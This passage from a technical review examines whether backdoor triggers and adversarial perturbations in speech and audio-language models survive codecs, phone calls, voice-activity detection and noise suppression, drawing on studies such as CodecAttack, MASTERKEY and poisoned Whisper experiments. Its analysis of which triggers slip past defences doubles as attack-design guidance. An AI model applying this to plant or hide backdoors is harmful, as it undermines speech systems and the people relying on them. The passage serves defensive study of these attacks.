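Better evidence about learned triggers and lossy codecs comes from images. JPEG, also a transform codec, converts small blocks of pixels into coefficients and rounds the ones for fine detail most coarsely. In *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, Li, Chen and Chen (2026) compressed poisoned image datasets before training on them. Stronger compression greatly reduced the attack success of many invisible triggers. Removing high frequencies from the triggered test images had a similar effect, which suggests that these triggers consisted largely of fine detail.

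Li and colleagues also found that an attacker who controls the encoder can make triggers survive, even if the victim uses an ordinary decoder. Their image results show that a codec can prevent a model from learning an invisible trigger. They don't give a success rate for any audio trigger, because images have no equivalent of a faint tone that is inaudible under a loud vowel but audible in a pause.

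### Evidence from adversarial perturbations

Researchers have tested codecs much more thoroughly on adversarial perturbations than on backdoor triggers. Adversarial perturbations are changes to a recording that an attacker computes to force a particular output from a trained, unpoisoned model.

The most detailed comparison is in *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, which introduced an attack called CodecAttack in May 2026. The paper compares CodecAttack's perturbations, which stay mostly in the frequencies that codecs preserve best, with perturbations that can change the waveform freely. The attackers took Opus compression into account when preparing both kinds, but not MP3 or AAC. An attack counted as successful if the model's answer contained the attacker's text word for word.

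The table shows success rates for two language models that accept audio, Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni. The speech clips were 50 bank requests, and the music clips were 45 tracks that the models had to check for copyright.

| Compression | CodecAttack, Qwen2-Audio, speech | Waveform perturbation, Qwen2-Audio, speech | CodecAttack, Qwen2.5-Omni, speech | CodecAttack, Qwen2.5-Omni, music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
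| None | 88% | – | 82% | 100% |
| Opus, 16 kbps | 10% | 2% | 36% | 29% |
| Opus, 32 kbps | 50% | 16% | 62% | 64% |
| Opus, 64 kbps | 80% | 24% | 76% | 93% |
| Opus, 128 kbps | 88% | 26% | 82% | 100% |
| MP3, 64 kbps | 74% | 22% | 80% | 84% |
| MP3, 128 kbps | 88% | 24% | 82% | 100% |
| AAC, 64 kbps | 2% | 0% | 54% | 56% |
| AAC, 128 kbps | 2% | 0% | 66% | 84% |

At 128 kbps, Opus and MP3 had no measurable effect on CodecAttack. The waveform perturbation did much worse, probably because it was weak to begin with. Its success rate on Opus stayed between 22% and 26% from 64 to 192 kbps. If compression had been the main obstacle in that range, the rate should have risen as the codec discarded less.

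CodecAttack was much more successful at low bitrates when it was prepared for compression. Without that preparation, its success on 40 music clips fell to zero after Opus at 32 kbps or below. The version prepared for compression succeeded on up to 60% of the same clips at these bitrates. By the Wilson formula, zero out of 40 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%.

Most puzzlingly, AAC almost completely stopped CodecAttack on speech with Qwen2-Audio but not with Qwen2.5-Omni. The paper attributes the damage to AAC's masking model and says the attack survives better in music because loud bass raises the masking threshold, which protects the perturbation. This conflicts with how codecs normally use masking, since a higher threshold permits coarser rounding.

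The bitrate results are also hard to reconcile with masking, because more bits should mean finer rounding and less damage. On speech, success with Qwen2.5-Omni was 66% at 96, 128 and 192 kbps. The paper also found that AAC moved Qwen2-Audio's internal representation of the attacked speech by the same amount at all three bitrates. A fixed filter, an untrimmed delay in the encoder, or an encoder that stopped using the extra bits would fit these results better. Realigning the decoded audio before giving it to the model would show whether delay is the cause. If it is, the near-zero result for AAC doesn't apply to triggers that still work when shifted in time.

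MP3 was known as a defence well before this. In *MP3 Compression To Diminish Adversarial Noise in End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020), Andronic, Kürzinger and colleagues attacked a speech recognition model by changing its log-mel features, then converted the features back into sound. The share of wrong characters in the transcripts was 17.8% for clean speech and 70.5% for the altered features. Converting the features into sound lowered it to 62.2%, and MP3 at 24 kbps lowered it by only another 4.8 percentage points, to 57.4%.

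This figure somewhat understates how much of the perturbation MP3 removed, because compression at 24 kbps also harms recognition. For speech with very faint white noise, the compression raised the error rate from 19.1% to 29.1%. Hossen and Hei (2022), in *aaeCAPTCHA*, note the same side effect in other studies of MP3 as a defence. They add that some attackers had already made perturbations that withstand MP3 by accounting for it in advance.

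### How far these results apply to backdoors

An attacker computes a perturbation from the exact responses of one trained model. The perturbation often consists of many small changes that work only in combination, so modest rounding can break it. A backdoored model, by contrast, learns its trigger from what many recordings of different speech have in common. That variety can make the backdoor tolerant of small changes, as with the typewriter click that worked at random positions. A codec that defeats perturbations may therefore leave a backdoor working.

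CodecAttack also has to make the model output an exact piece of text, sometimes a whole sentence, while a trigger for speaker identification only has to change one label. The perturbation results are a closer guide to backdoors that replace a transcript with a planted phrase, but even those backdoors differ because the model has already learned the phrase in training.

How well a small added sound survives Opus depends more on its frequency than on how the attacker made it. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* compared perturbations before and after Opus at 16 kbps, using a similarity score that is 1 for an unchanged shape and 0 for an unrelated one. For both CodecAttack and the waveform perturbation, the score was about 0.76 below 400 hertz and about 0.3 above 4,000 hertz. Squaring these scores gives the share of the remaining energy that still matches the original shape, about 58% at low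 frequencies and 9% at high ones. CodecAttack did better because 88.4% of its energy was below 4,000 hertz, compared with 70.1% for the waveform perturbation.

An added trigger of similar loudness should also survive better at low frequencies. But these perturbations were loud, only about 6 decibels below the speech, while the tones Zhai and colleagues used were far fainter. At 16 kbps, a tone that quiet would probably lose much more of its shape than the perturbations did. Triggers based on speaking speed or a person's voice are properties of the speech itself, so measurements of small added sounds offer little guidance about them.

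## What do phone lines and speech codecs do to a trigger?

MP3, AAC and Opus have to handle music, so they can carry almost any sound. Most mobile phone codecs compress the signal far more by assuming that it is a voice. A trigger that resembles speech should therefore survive a call much better than one that doesn't. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, because only one published experiment seems to have sent a trigger over a real phone line.

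The standards for the main phone codecs are ITU's *Pulse code modulation (PCM) of voice frequencies* (1988) for G.711, ETSI's *TS 126 090* (2016) for AMR, 3GPP's *AMR Wideband speech codec; Transcoding functions* (2001) for AMR-WB, and 3GPP's *General description of the coder* for EVS. The ITU is the UN telecommunications agency, 3GPP writes the standards for mobile networks, and ETSI publishes them in Europe.

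| Codec | Samples per second | Kilobits per second | What it stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| G.711 | 8,000 | 64 | Every sample, rounded |
| AMR | 8,000 | 4.75–12.2 | Settings for a model of a voice |
| AMR-WB | 16,000 | 6.6–23.85 | Settings for a model of a voice |
| EVS | 8,000 to 48,000 | 5.9–128 | Settings for a model of a voice, or transform coefficients |

### G.711 keeps almost everything in its band

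G.711 dates from 1972 and is still the usual codec on digital landlines. It stores each sample in eight bits, with small steps for quiet samples and large steps for loud ones. The American version follows the curve

y = sign(x) · ln(1 + 255·|x|) / ln(256),

where x is the sample as a fraction of the maximum, and rounds y. For all but the quietest samples, the error is at most about 3% of the sample's own value.

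The calculated rounding noise is about 38 decibels below loud speech. It spreads over all frequencies up to 4,000 hertz, so a band 40 hertz wide contains a hundredth of it, which is 58 decibels below the speech. The tones used by Zhai and colleagues are 45 decibels below the loudest speech, so they would stay above the noise in such a band even during a vowel, when MP3 would probably lose them.

During a pause in speech, how distorted the tone gets depends on how loudly the caller speaks. The European version's smallest step is 1/2048 of the maximum. The tone's amplitude is about 11 steps if the speech uses the full range, but barely one step if the speech is 20 decibels quieter, which leaves the tone badly distorted.

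G.711 also preserves phase, because it stores the waveform itself. A trigger that fits in the telephone band should therefore survive G.711 almost intact.

### How AMR and EVS describe a voice

For 20 milliseconds of sound, G.711 uses 1,280 bits and AMR uses between 95 and 244. That is at most one and a half bits per sample, too few to store a waveform directly. AMR instead stores the settings of a simple model of a voice:

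1. A filter represents the throat and mouth. It predicts each sample from the previous ones by linear prediction: s(n) = a₁·s(n−1) + … + a₁₀·s(n−10) + e(n). The ten weights describe the resonances that distinguish one vowel from another. AMR-WB uses 16 weights.
2. An excitation e(n) represents the sound that enters the throat. It combines a copy of the recent excitation, delayed by the pitch period T, with a few new pulses c(n): e(n) = g₁·e(n−T) + g₂·c(n).
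3. The encoder tries many delays and pulse patterns, passes the results through the filter, and keeps the one that comes closest to the recording. The comparison tolerates larger errors at frequencies where the speech is loud.

At its lowest bitrate, AMR can place only two new pulses in every 5 milliseconds. At its highest, it can place ten.

EVS, the newest of these codecs, is mandatory for voice calls on 5G networks, according to *Enhanced Voice Services (EVS)*, a page by the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS. It switches between a voice model and transform coding depending on the content, according to VoiceAge EVS's *EVS Standard*. At 48 kilobits per second it uses only transform coding, according to 3GPP's *Description of the transmitted parameter indices*. EVS can therefore encode the same trigger either way. An added sound might even change which method the encoder chooses, and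 therefore how it encodes the speech underneath.

### Sounds that no voice makes

A pure tone on its own suits linear prediction well, because two weights predict it exactly:

x(n) = 2·cos(ω)·x(n−1) − x(n−2).

When the tone plays under speech, however, the encoder has to fit its filter to the voice and use its few pulses for the voice too. This leaves almost no capacity to encode a tone 40 decibels quieter.

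Each key on a phone keypad produces two tones at once, which automated phone menus use to identify the key. 3GPP's *Performance with DTMF tones* reports a test of these tones through GSM half-rate, an older voice-model codec, with ten samples of each of 16 signals. A standard detector recognised the tones poorly even with exact frequencies, no other sound and error-free transmission. The report notes an exception at a relatively high level, 12 decibels below the codec's maximum for each tone. By calculation, the tones of Zhai and colleagues would be at least 33 decibels quieter than that.

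Low-rate voice codecs cannot guarantee to reproduce keypad tones, so IETF's *RTP Payload for DTMF Digits, Telephony Tones, and Telephony Signals*, an internet standard, defines a way to send key presses as data. An attacker's tone still has to pass through the codec as audio. But a distorted tone that a keypad detector rejects might activate a backdoor, because the detector checks frequencies strictly, whereas a mel filter is wide.

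Clicks should do better, since a burst of pulses resembles what the excitation already contains. In *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, clicks worked on digital files for up to 50 target speakers, with success rates of up to 95.04%. A voice codec would probably preserve the burst of energy but change its tone colour, and it might make the start too quiet. According to 3GPP's *Outline description*, AMR-WB predicts the strength of new pulses from earlier ones and stores only a correction, which suits gradual changes better than sudden ones.

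Birdsong is harder for a phone codec to reproduce. Krčo and colleagues cite an earlier attack whose triggers imitated birdsong and footsteps. Much birdsong lies above 2,000 hertz, and a call with 8,000 samples per second loses everything above 4,000 hertz. AMR predicts a repeating sound from its recent past, using a pitch delay of roughly 20 to 143 samples, which covers pitches from 56 to 400 hertz. A whistle at 3,000 hertz repeats every 2.7 samples, but the encoder can use a delay of several whole cycles while the note is steady. When the note glides, it no longer matches its recent past, and the codec has to rebuild it from a handful of pulses.

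The phase filter of Xiong and colleagues delays a band a few hundred hertz wide around 4,000 hertz. AMR keeps only the lower half of that band. AMR-WB keeps all of it, but its 16 weights can describe at most eight resonances, about one for every 800 hertz of the range it encodes. That is too coarse to give the delayed band its own timing, so the delay could survive only through the excitation. Speech has little energy near 4,000 hertz, so getting the waveform wrong there adds little to the error the encoder tries to minimize. This trigger therefore seems likely to weaken considerably at low bitrates, although nobody appears to have tested it. AMR-WB replaces sound above 6,400 hertz with shaped noise, so a tone there would come out as a hiss.

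### Pauses, lost packets and second encodings

A faint trigger is most likely to work in the pauses between words, but many calls don't transmit the pauses. With silence suppression, the sender stops encoding when nobody speaks and occasionally sends a rough description of the background, which the receiver uses to generate artificial "comfort noise". ITU added a comfort noise format to G.711 in 2000, 3GPP (2012) lists a separate comfort noise specification for AMR, and VoiceAge lists comfort noise among the features of EVS.

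In that case, a tone that plays through the pause reaches the model as noise. If the tone was the loudest sound in the pause, the noise may still be stronger around its frequency, because the sender's description of the pause includes a coarse spectrum. A loud trigger is more likely to count as activity, and the sender then encodes it normally.

Internet calls usually travel in packets of about 20 milliseconds, and some packets never arrive. The receiver covers the gap by extending the sound before it. If a network loses 3% of packets independently, a 20-millisecond tone that spans two packets has about a 6% chance of being at least partly lost. A trigger that lasts for a whole three-second clip would lose four or five of its 150 packets on average, which should matter little to a model trained with the trigger running through the whole recording.

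Packet repair can also imitate a trigger. The method the ITU added to G.711 in 1999 repeats the last cycle of the voice, fades it out and goes silent after 60 milliseconds. A 100-millisecond gap therefore leaves 40 milliseconds of zeros, about as long as the silence Ye and colleagues used as a trigger. If a model responded to such silence anywhere in a clip, a bad connection could activate the backdoor for an ordinary caller.

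When a call crosses between networks with different codecs, equipment between them decodes the speech and encodes it again. A second pass through G.711 changes nothing if the version and volume stay the same, because every sample is already at a level that G.711 allows. A voice-model codec fits its filter and pulses again to the previous codec's output, so errors accumulate. 3GPP's *Quality under tandeming conditions* describes listening tests of GSM half-rate after two passes, and ETSI's performance report on AMR has a chapter on repeated coding. Both concern speech quality, which can stay high even when a faint trigger disappears. EVS avoids some conversions because it has a mode compatible with AMR-WB.

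### The MASTERKEY phone calls

The experiment on a real phone line is MASTERKEY, which Guo and colleagues presented at the MobiCom conference in October 2023. Their trigger is about three seconds of synthetic speech. They designed its voice to be as close as possible to all the speakers in a large collection at once, then added the speech to the training data under every speaker's name. A speaker verification model trained on this data should accept the voice as almost any customer's, including customers who enrol later.

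Guo and colleagues put a simulated phone version of the trigger into the training data and played the original during the call. Their simulation added white noise 6 decibels below the speech, kept only frequencies from 300 to 3,400 hertz, and rounded the samples to six bits, but it did not include a speech codec. The noise is by far the harshest of these steps, with a quarter of the energy of the speech.

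The researchers had no server on a telephone network, so they used a second phone to stand in for the bank. They called it, played the trigger into the first phone's microphone and gave the sound received by the second phone to the models. An attempt succeeded if the similarity score between the trigger and an enrolled speaker exceeded 0.75.

Success over the phone fell notably when the training data didn't include the simulated distortion. For attacks trained with the distortion, the paper reports a consistent 80% across six models, about the same as without a phone. Its next paragraph gives an average of over 60%, perhaps because that figure also includes the attacks without simulation, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

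The paper doesn't give the number of calls or specify whether they went over a landline, a mobile connection or the internet, so the codec is unknown. The percentages are shares of the enrolled speakers, of whom there were 310 in the main tests. One recording of the trigger can be compared with all of them, so even a rate of 80% could come from a single call.

Some of the trigger's success doesn't depend on the backdoor. On digital files, the trigger already passed as 52.2% of the enrolled speakers on an unpoisoned VGG-M model and 64.1% on an unpoisoned ECAPA, presumably because an average voice resembles many people. Poisoning raised these rates to 87.5% and 79.6%. Correcting for the unpoisoned rates in the same way as for false activations, the backdoor worked on about 74% of the remaining speakers for VGG-M and 43% for ECAPA. The other four models had unpoisoned rates below 5%, so their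 results are much better evidence that the backdoor works. Guo and colleagues don't report the unpoisoned models' rates over the phone.

The result is also weak evidence about triggers other than voices, because MASTERKEY's trigger is speech, which phone codecs are built to carry. Guo and colleagues also tried an attack modelled on one by Zhai and colleagues, with 40 tones between 0 and 20,000 hertz, each for a different group of speakers. If the tones were evenly spaced, only about six would fall within the telephone band, so a phone call could not carry the triggers for most groups.

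No later published study seems to have tested a trigger over a real call, or through G.711, AMR or EVS. In 2026, Krčo and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues both approximated a phone line with filtering or resampling alone, so their results leave out the effects of voice models, comfort noise and packet repair. The codec may do little extra damage to Krčo and colleagues' trigger, which is a person's own voice, at least at higher bitrates.

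### Neural codecs

Neural codecs replace the hand-designed model of a voice with one learned from recordings. An encoder network turns each short stretch of sound into a list of numbers z. The codec then looks up the closest entry q₁ in a learned table, subtracts it, looks up the remainder in a second table, and so on:

r₁ = z − q₁, r₂ = r₁ − q₂, …, with z ≈ q₁ + q₂ + … + qₘ.

A neural audio codec stores sound as positions in a table, called tokens, and a decoder network rebuilds a similar sound from them. *TokenSynth* (2025), a paper on musical instrument synthesis, notes that this gives much better quality than MP3 at low bitrates. *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (Park, Kando, Saito and colleagues, 2026) lists speech synthesis, speech recognition and audio generation among the uses of the tokens. If a model takes tokens as its input, a trigger that changes no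 token cannot affect it.

EnCodec, Meta's neural codec, produces 75 lists per second, each with one entry number from each table in use. A table has 1,024 entries, so each entry number takes 10 bits and each table uses 750 bits per second. That allows eight tables at 6 kilobits per second and four at 3 kilobits. The early tables capture the main features of the sound and the later ones add fine corrections, so lowering the bitrate removes the fine corrections where a faint trigger would be.

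No one appears to have tested a backdoor trigger through a neural codec. The closest evidence comes from audio watermarks. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) explains that most watermarks sit in the waveform or the spectrogram, where encoding and rebuilding the sound can severely disrupt them. *NeuMark* (2026) attributes the loss to a mismatch between the watermark and the structure that the codec preserves. It instead spreads a 16-bit message over the codec's tables, which makes the watermark considerably more robust.

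*Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) reports that after EnCodec at 6 kilobits per second, the detector still found a watermark called DeltaMark in 92.5% of recordings but recovered its message in only 37.0%. At 3 kilobits, these rates fell to 54.6% and 4.1%. A version trained without exposure to EnCodec was detectable in 90.5% of recordings at 6 kilobits, and in 87.0% after four passes at 24 kilobits. Watermarks placed in the waveform deteriorated faster.

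The detection rates are the better comparison for a trigger, because a backdoored model only needs to detect that the trigger is present. But they probably overstate how reliably a model would detect faint triggers, because DeltaMark has a purpose-built detector. The watermarks that Chen and colleagues used as triggers would be a natural first test. A siren or a typewriter click is much louder than a watermark and should survive more easily, provided the codec's training data included similar sounds.

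## Do voice-activity detection and noise suppression remove the trigger?

Voice-activity detection and noise suppression both discard sound that isn't speech, so either may remove a trigger that isn't part of the voice. A voice-activity detector keeps some stretches of audio and deletes the rest, so it can't separate a trigger from a word that sounds at the same moment. A noise suppressor sometimes can, because it turns individual frequencies up or down from moment to moment.

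### How Silero scores a recording

The published tests of detectors on triggers mostly use Silero VAD, a small open-source network that several programs run before Whisper. At 16,000 samples per second, it takes 512 new samples at a time, which is 32 milliseconds of sound. *CoreML Speech Models*, a page on versions for Apple devices, shows that the current network also receives the previous 64 samples and carries a memory of earlier chunks. *silero vad v6*, a page on another version, gives the order of operations:

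1. A Fourier transform splits the chunk into frequencies.
2. Four convolutional layers turn these into a list of patterns c(t).
3. An LSTM combines the patterns with its memory of the earlier chunks: h(t) = LSTM(c(t), h(t−1)).
4. A final layer reduces the result to one number a(t), and a sigmoid function converts that into a probability of speech: p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(t))).

Because of the memory, the same sound can score differently after a sentence than on its own. This helps with ordinary speech, since a faint hiss in the middle of a sentence is probably a consonant, but it can also keep a trigger from being removed.

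The software then cuts the audio according to these scores. *Speech activity detection with Silero VAD*, a manual page for the phonetics program Praat, describes one set of rules. With the standard settings, a speech segment starts when a score exceeds 0.5 and ends once scores have stayed below 0.35 for 0.1 seconds. The program discards segments shorter than 0.25 seconds, joins segments less than 0.2 seconds apart, and finally extends each one by 0.03 seconds on both sides.

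If a voice-activity detector uses a higher threshold to start a speech segment than to continue one, the trigger's position affects whether it is kept. A sound that scores 0.4, between the two thresholds, can't start a segment, but it extends the current one if it comes directly after a word.

### A click between words and a click under a word

Suppose someone says "open the server room" with a pause in the middle, and the same 0.2-second click occurs once in the pause and once under a word. The scores in this timeline are invented, and the last column follows from Praat's rules.

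| Time | Sound | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.4 s | Silence | 0.02 | Cut, except the last 0.03 s |
| 0.4–1.4 s | "open the" | 0.95 | Kept |
| 1.4–1.8 s | Pause | 0.05 | Cut, except the first 0.03 s |
| 1.8–2.0 s | Click alone | 0.30 | Cut |
| 2.0–2.4 s | Pause | 0.05 | Cut, except the last 0.03 s |
| 2.4–2.8 s | "server" | 0.95 | Kept |
| 2.8–3.0 s | "room" begins, with the click under it | 0.85 | Kept, including the click |
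| 3.0–3.4 s | "room" ends | 0.95 | Kept |
| 3.4–4.0 s | Silence | 0.02 | Cut, except the first 0.03 s |

The click in the pause would disappear even if it scored 0.9, because it is too short to count as a segment of its own. The click under "room" stays because the detector cannot delete it without deleting the word.

Other software would keep both clicks. Tessl's *voice activity detection*, a documentation page for faster-whisper (a faster version of Whisper), gives defaults of 2 seconds of silence before a segment ends and 0.4 seconds of padding on each side. The pause in the example lasts only one second, so the segment continues through it. NVIDIA uses 0.3 seconds of padding in an example for preparing training data. Settings like these keep the beginnings and ends of words, along with any trigger close to a word. Whether Silero removes a trigger can therefore depend more on these settings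 than on the network.

### Everyday sounds on Whisper

The most detailed test comes from Bartolini and colleagues, who poisoned the smallest Whisper model with everyday sounds. They asked seven people to record 100 robot instructions each, then attached a sound to the beginning or end of some recordings and added a command to the transcript. For instance, they paired a car horn with "shut down" and a hydraulic lift with "move forward and stop". The other sounds were a finger snap and a forklift's reversing alarm with either two or three beeps.

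They tested each trigger after speech, before speech, alone, in industrial noise and over unintelligible background talk. With 5% of the training data poisoned, all five triggers reached an average attack success rate of about 90% when attached to speech. The hydraulic lift sound reached barely 60% when played alone. The researchers suspect it resembled the industrial background noise in their training data, which the model had learned to ignore.

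They tested the defence on 25 models trained with 2% of the data poisoned, five for each trigger. The defence deleted every chunk of a recording that scored below a threshold. They tried all 18 combinations of three thresholds (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7), two chunk sizes (512 and 1,024 samples) and three volume factors (0.1, 0.3 and 0.5). They turned the recording down by the volume factor before scoring it and restored the volume afterwards. In early tests, turning recordings down had lowered the scores of non-speech sounds but left those of speech about the same.

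Silero almost eliminated the finger snap and the hydraulic lift at every threshold. The horn and the reversing alarms were much harder to remove when they came after speech or played over background talk. The worst case was the horn after speech, where attack success fell only from about 90% to about 60%.

Bartolini and colleagues suggest that Silero's memory lets part of a sudden sound through, because the earlier chunks of a long sentence may keep the score high for a while after it ends. This would explain why triggers were harder to remove after speech than before it, but not why some sounds survived better than others. The finger snap is the shortest of the five, so a high score left over from the sentence should preserve it best, yet it almost disappeared.

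The type of sound probably matters too. A horn and a reversing alarm have a steady pitch, like a vowel, whereas a snap and a hydraulic hiss spread their energy over many frequencies. A speech detector could plausibly mistake the horn and alarm for a voice more often. This is an inference, and comparing a horn with a hiss of the same length and loudness would test it. Background talk is still speech even when it is unintelligible, so a detector that works correctly keeps it, along with any trigger that overlaps it.

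Lowering the volume usually helped the detector remove the trigger, but a finger snap after speech got through more often at lower volumes. The researchers could not explain why. Even then, the snap succeeded much less often than it did without the detector.

Removing more triggers also meant removing more speech. On recordings without triggers, the word error rate rose from 1% with no detector to 9.5% with the most damaging settings. Bartolini and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.7, a volume factor of 0.5 and 512-sample chunks, which blocked most attacks at a word error rate of 4%. A volume factor of 0.3 gave slightly better protection but an error rate of 5%. Their test set had only 70 recordings, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

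Some of the extra errors probably come from deleting chunks one by one. Words contain short silences, such as the closure before a "p" or "t", and soft consonants that may get low speech scores. Praat's rules for joining and padding segments keep words intact, but they also preserve nearby triggers.

The results therefore don't carry over to transcription software with generous settings. Bartolini and colleagues attached their triggers directly to the speech. Under the faster-whisper defaults, a one-second horn after a sentence would be too short to end the segment, so the whole horn would stay in the audio. A finger snap just before a sentence would fall within the 0.4 seconds of padding, so it would stay too. These are calculations from the documented rules. The detector might leave such an attack almost unaffected even if all its scores were correct.

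### Speed, emotion and noise in audio language models

*Hidden in the Noise* tested Silero on triggers that are part of the speech. It poisoned 5% of the training data for three language models that accept audio, to make them answer harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. The table shows attack success rates before and after Silero.

| Trigger | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiniCPM-o | Average |
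|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background noise | 82% → 3% | 98% → 0% | 86% → 1% | 88.7% → 1.3% |
| Speed | 100% → 55% | 100% → 95% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 83.3% |
| Emotion | 100% → 35% | 100% → 97.9% | 100% → 96% | 100% → 76.3% |
| Accent | 34.3% → 15% | 40.7% → 42.2% | 78.2% → 68% | 51.1% → 41.7% |
| Volume | 6.2% → 6.2% | 5.2% → 3.8% | 3.4% → 3.4% | 4.9% → 4.5% |

Benign accuracy is the share of harmful requests without a trigger that the model refuses. With Silero in place, the speed-triggered models refused every such request, so their success rates need no correction for false activations. The lowest refusal rate for emotion was 93.2%, on Qwen2-Audio. Even if the remaining 6.8% were all false activations, the emotion trigger would, by calculation, still have worked on about 30% of requests.

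Volume triggers hardly worked even without Silero, so their low rates afterwards say nothing about the detector.

The near-total loss of the noise trigger is surprising because a voice-activity detector like Silero only marks when speech occurs, although *Hidden in the Noise* describes it as removing background noise and isolating the voice. If the noise ran under the whole recording, cutting the pauses would leave the noise under the words. The models may have learned to recognise the noise mainly from the pauses, where a faint sound changes the log-mel values most. The trigger would then fail even though much of the noise remained. If the noise was mostly outside the speech, cutting the non-speech parts could have removed most of it.

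This result also differs from the one for Whisper, where horns over background talk often survived. The two experiments used different tasks, models and sounds, so they don't contradict each other. They show that the category "noise trigger" is too broad for predicting what a detector will do.

### Why speed survived in some models and not in others

Changing the speed of a recording changes both the rhythm within words and the length of the pauses. Silero deletes pauses but doesn't change the rhythm within words. The speed trigger should therefore still work on a model that learned the rhythm, but be less effective on one that learned the pauses or the total length.

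A hypothetical 6-second request that includes 1.5 seconds of pauses lasts 7.5 seconds when slowed to 80% speed. If a detector then cuts all the pauses, 5.6 seconds remain, less than the original 6. A model that had learned to treat a long recording as the trigger would no longer respond.

If the trigger were faster speech instead, the same model would make the opposite mistake. The request lasts 4.8 seconds at 125% of normal speed, and the ordinary request without pauses lasts 4.5 seconds, so the ordinary one would cause false activations. Qwen2-Audio had no false activations with the speed trigger, so total length could explain its result only if the trigger was slower speech.

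However, Qwen2-Audio also lost most of the emotion trigger and more than half of the accent trigger, while the other two models lost little of either, so the cause is probably not specific to speed. Emotional speech has its own pattern of pauses, so a reliance on pauses could explain the large losses for both speed and emotion. The abrupt joins left by cutting might also disrupt Qwen2-Audio more, or it might have learned all its triggers less firmly.

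Two models can both reach a 100% success rate even if one has learned the trigger more firmly. When *Hidden in the Noise* varied the amount of poisoning, MiniCPM-o reached 85.6% success with 2% of the data poisoned, while the two Qwen models typically needed more poisoned data for speed and noise triggers. That could explain why the trigger still worked on MiniCPM-o after Silero, but it doesn't explain the gap between the two Qwen models.

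Differences in model design are another possible explanation. *Hidden in the Noise* describes Qwen2-Audio as turning sound into discrete tokens and MiniCPM-o as using continuous values. Rounding to tokens could discard fine timing, but then the speed trigger should also have failed before Silero was applied. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* points out that in models of this kind, a trigger has to survive the conversion from sound to text and remain a distinct feature at the end. Each model may preserve a different part of the same change in speed.

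Chance could also contribute, because success varied so much between identically trained models in Krčo and colleagues' telephone test. A useful experiment would replace the pauses with silence of the same length instead of deleting them. If the speed trigger then recovered on Qwen2-Audio, timing would be the cause. A trigger based on a speaker's own voice should depend much less on pauses, because the detector keeps the parts that contain the voice.

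### Silence at the end of a recording

Ye and colleagues report that a trigger made of inserted silence escaped two voice-activity detectors, Silero and python-vad, even though silence looks like the easiest trigger to remove because it contains no speech. Their evidence is plots for two recordings, in which the detectors did not single out the added silence. They did not trim the recordings and measure attack success afterwards, so the test does not show whether the backdoor still works after trimming.

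Bartolini and colleagues object that Ye and colleagues give no settings, and assume that Ye's group ran both detectors with the defaults. Bartolini's own grid shows how much the settings matter, so Bartolini and colleagues argue against dismissing detectors on this evidence.

With common settings, though, the silence is too short to remove. It lasts 37.5 milliseconds, slightly longer than one Silero chunk, and Praat's rules end a segment only after 100 milliseconds without speech. If the recording stops mid-sentence and the zeros follow, the detector treats them as a brief gap in the speech. Deleting chunks individually would be stricter, but the zeros fill at most one whole chunk, and that chunk's score still depends on the speech just before it.

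The outcome changes if the recording already ends with a pause. A 37.5-millisecond trigger added after 300 milliseconds of natural silence makes the gap long enough to end the segment. Praat's rules then keep only the first 30 milliseconds after the last word, which cuts the trigger. The 0.4 seconds of padding in faster-whisper would keep both the pause and the trigger. So the trigger could survive in some clips and disappear in others from the same collection.

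Ye and colleagues also tested a version that fills the extra 600 samples with a piece of the recording instead of silence (wrap padding). It succeeded in 98.8% to 99.5% of cases. A voice-activity detector should keep that piece if it contains speech.

### The Wiener gain

Noise suppression leaves the length of a recording unchanged. It splits each frame into frequencies and multiplies each of them by a gain, usually between 0 and 1. The classic choice is the Wiener gain, named after the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Let Y = S + N be the recorded value at one frequency in one frame, where S is speech and N is noise. The suppressor estimates the speech as G · Y. If speech and noise are unrelated and have average energies P_S and P_N, the expected squared error is

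error = (1 − G)² · P_S + G² · P_N.

The first term is the speech that the suppressor loses, and the second is the noise that it lets through. Setting the derivative with respect to G to zero gives the best compromise:

G = P_S / (P_S + P_N).

The gain G is 0.99 where speech has 100 times the energy of the noise, which leaves the signal almost unchanged, and about 0.01 where the noise has 100 times the energy of the speech. The gain scales speech and noise together, so a trigger under a loud vowel keeps its strength relative to the vowel.

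In practice, the suppressor has to estimate P_N. A common method tracks the lowest energy at each frequency over the past second or two, on the assumption that speech comes and goes while noise stays. The suppressor therefore treats any steady sound as noise.

The mel example from earlier shows the effect. The energy at one frequency was 10,000 units during a vowel and 1 unit in a pause, and the trigger added 100 units to both. If the trigger is a steady tone, the suppressor learns a noise energy of 101:

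- In the pause, the recording contains 101 units, exactly what the suppressor expects from noise. The estimated speech energy is zero, and so is the gain.
- During the vowel, the gain is about 10,000 / 10,101, or 0.99, so the tone stays.

Now suppose the trigger is a brief click in the pause. The noise estimate is still 1 unit when the click arrives, so the suppressor treats the other 100 units as speech, sets the gain to 100 / 101, and passes the click almost unchanged. This kind of suppressor therefore keeps a click that a voice-activity detector would cut. A horn starts suddenly and then stays constant, so its beginning would pass, but a long blast would fade as the noise estimate rose.

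Even the steady tone may not disappear from the pauses. Many suppressors never let the gain fall below a minimum, because removing noise completely leaves unnatural artefacts. A minimum gain of 0.1 reduces the energy in a pause by a factor of 100 at every frequency. The tone falls from 101 units to 1.01 and the background around it from 1 to 0.01, so the tone stands out as much as before. The tones that Zhai and colleagues used would end up 65 decibels below the loudest speech instead of 45, still above Whisper's floor. A model might not respond to the quieter version, though, since it learned the tone at its original level.

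The Wiener gain is a positive number, so it doesn't change the phase at any frequency and should leave most of a phase trigger intact while someone is speaking.

### Neural masks

Newer suppressors use a neural network to choose the gains, which together form a mask. The network learns to recover clean speech from mixtures of speech and recorded noise. It can suppress sudden sounds as well as steady ones if they resemble the noise in its training data.

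*Towards Robust Speech Models* (2025) is one of the few direct tests on triggers. Its network, ComplexMTASS, splits a recording into a speech track and a noise track. It uses complex masks, which can change phase as well as magnitude:

estimated speech = (M₁ + i·M₂) · Y.

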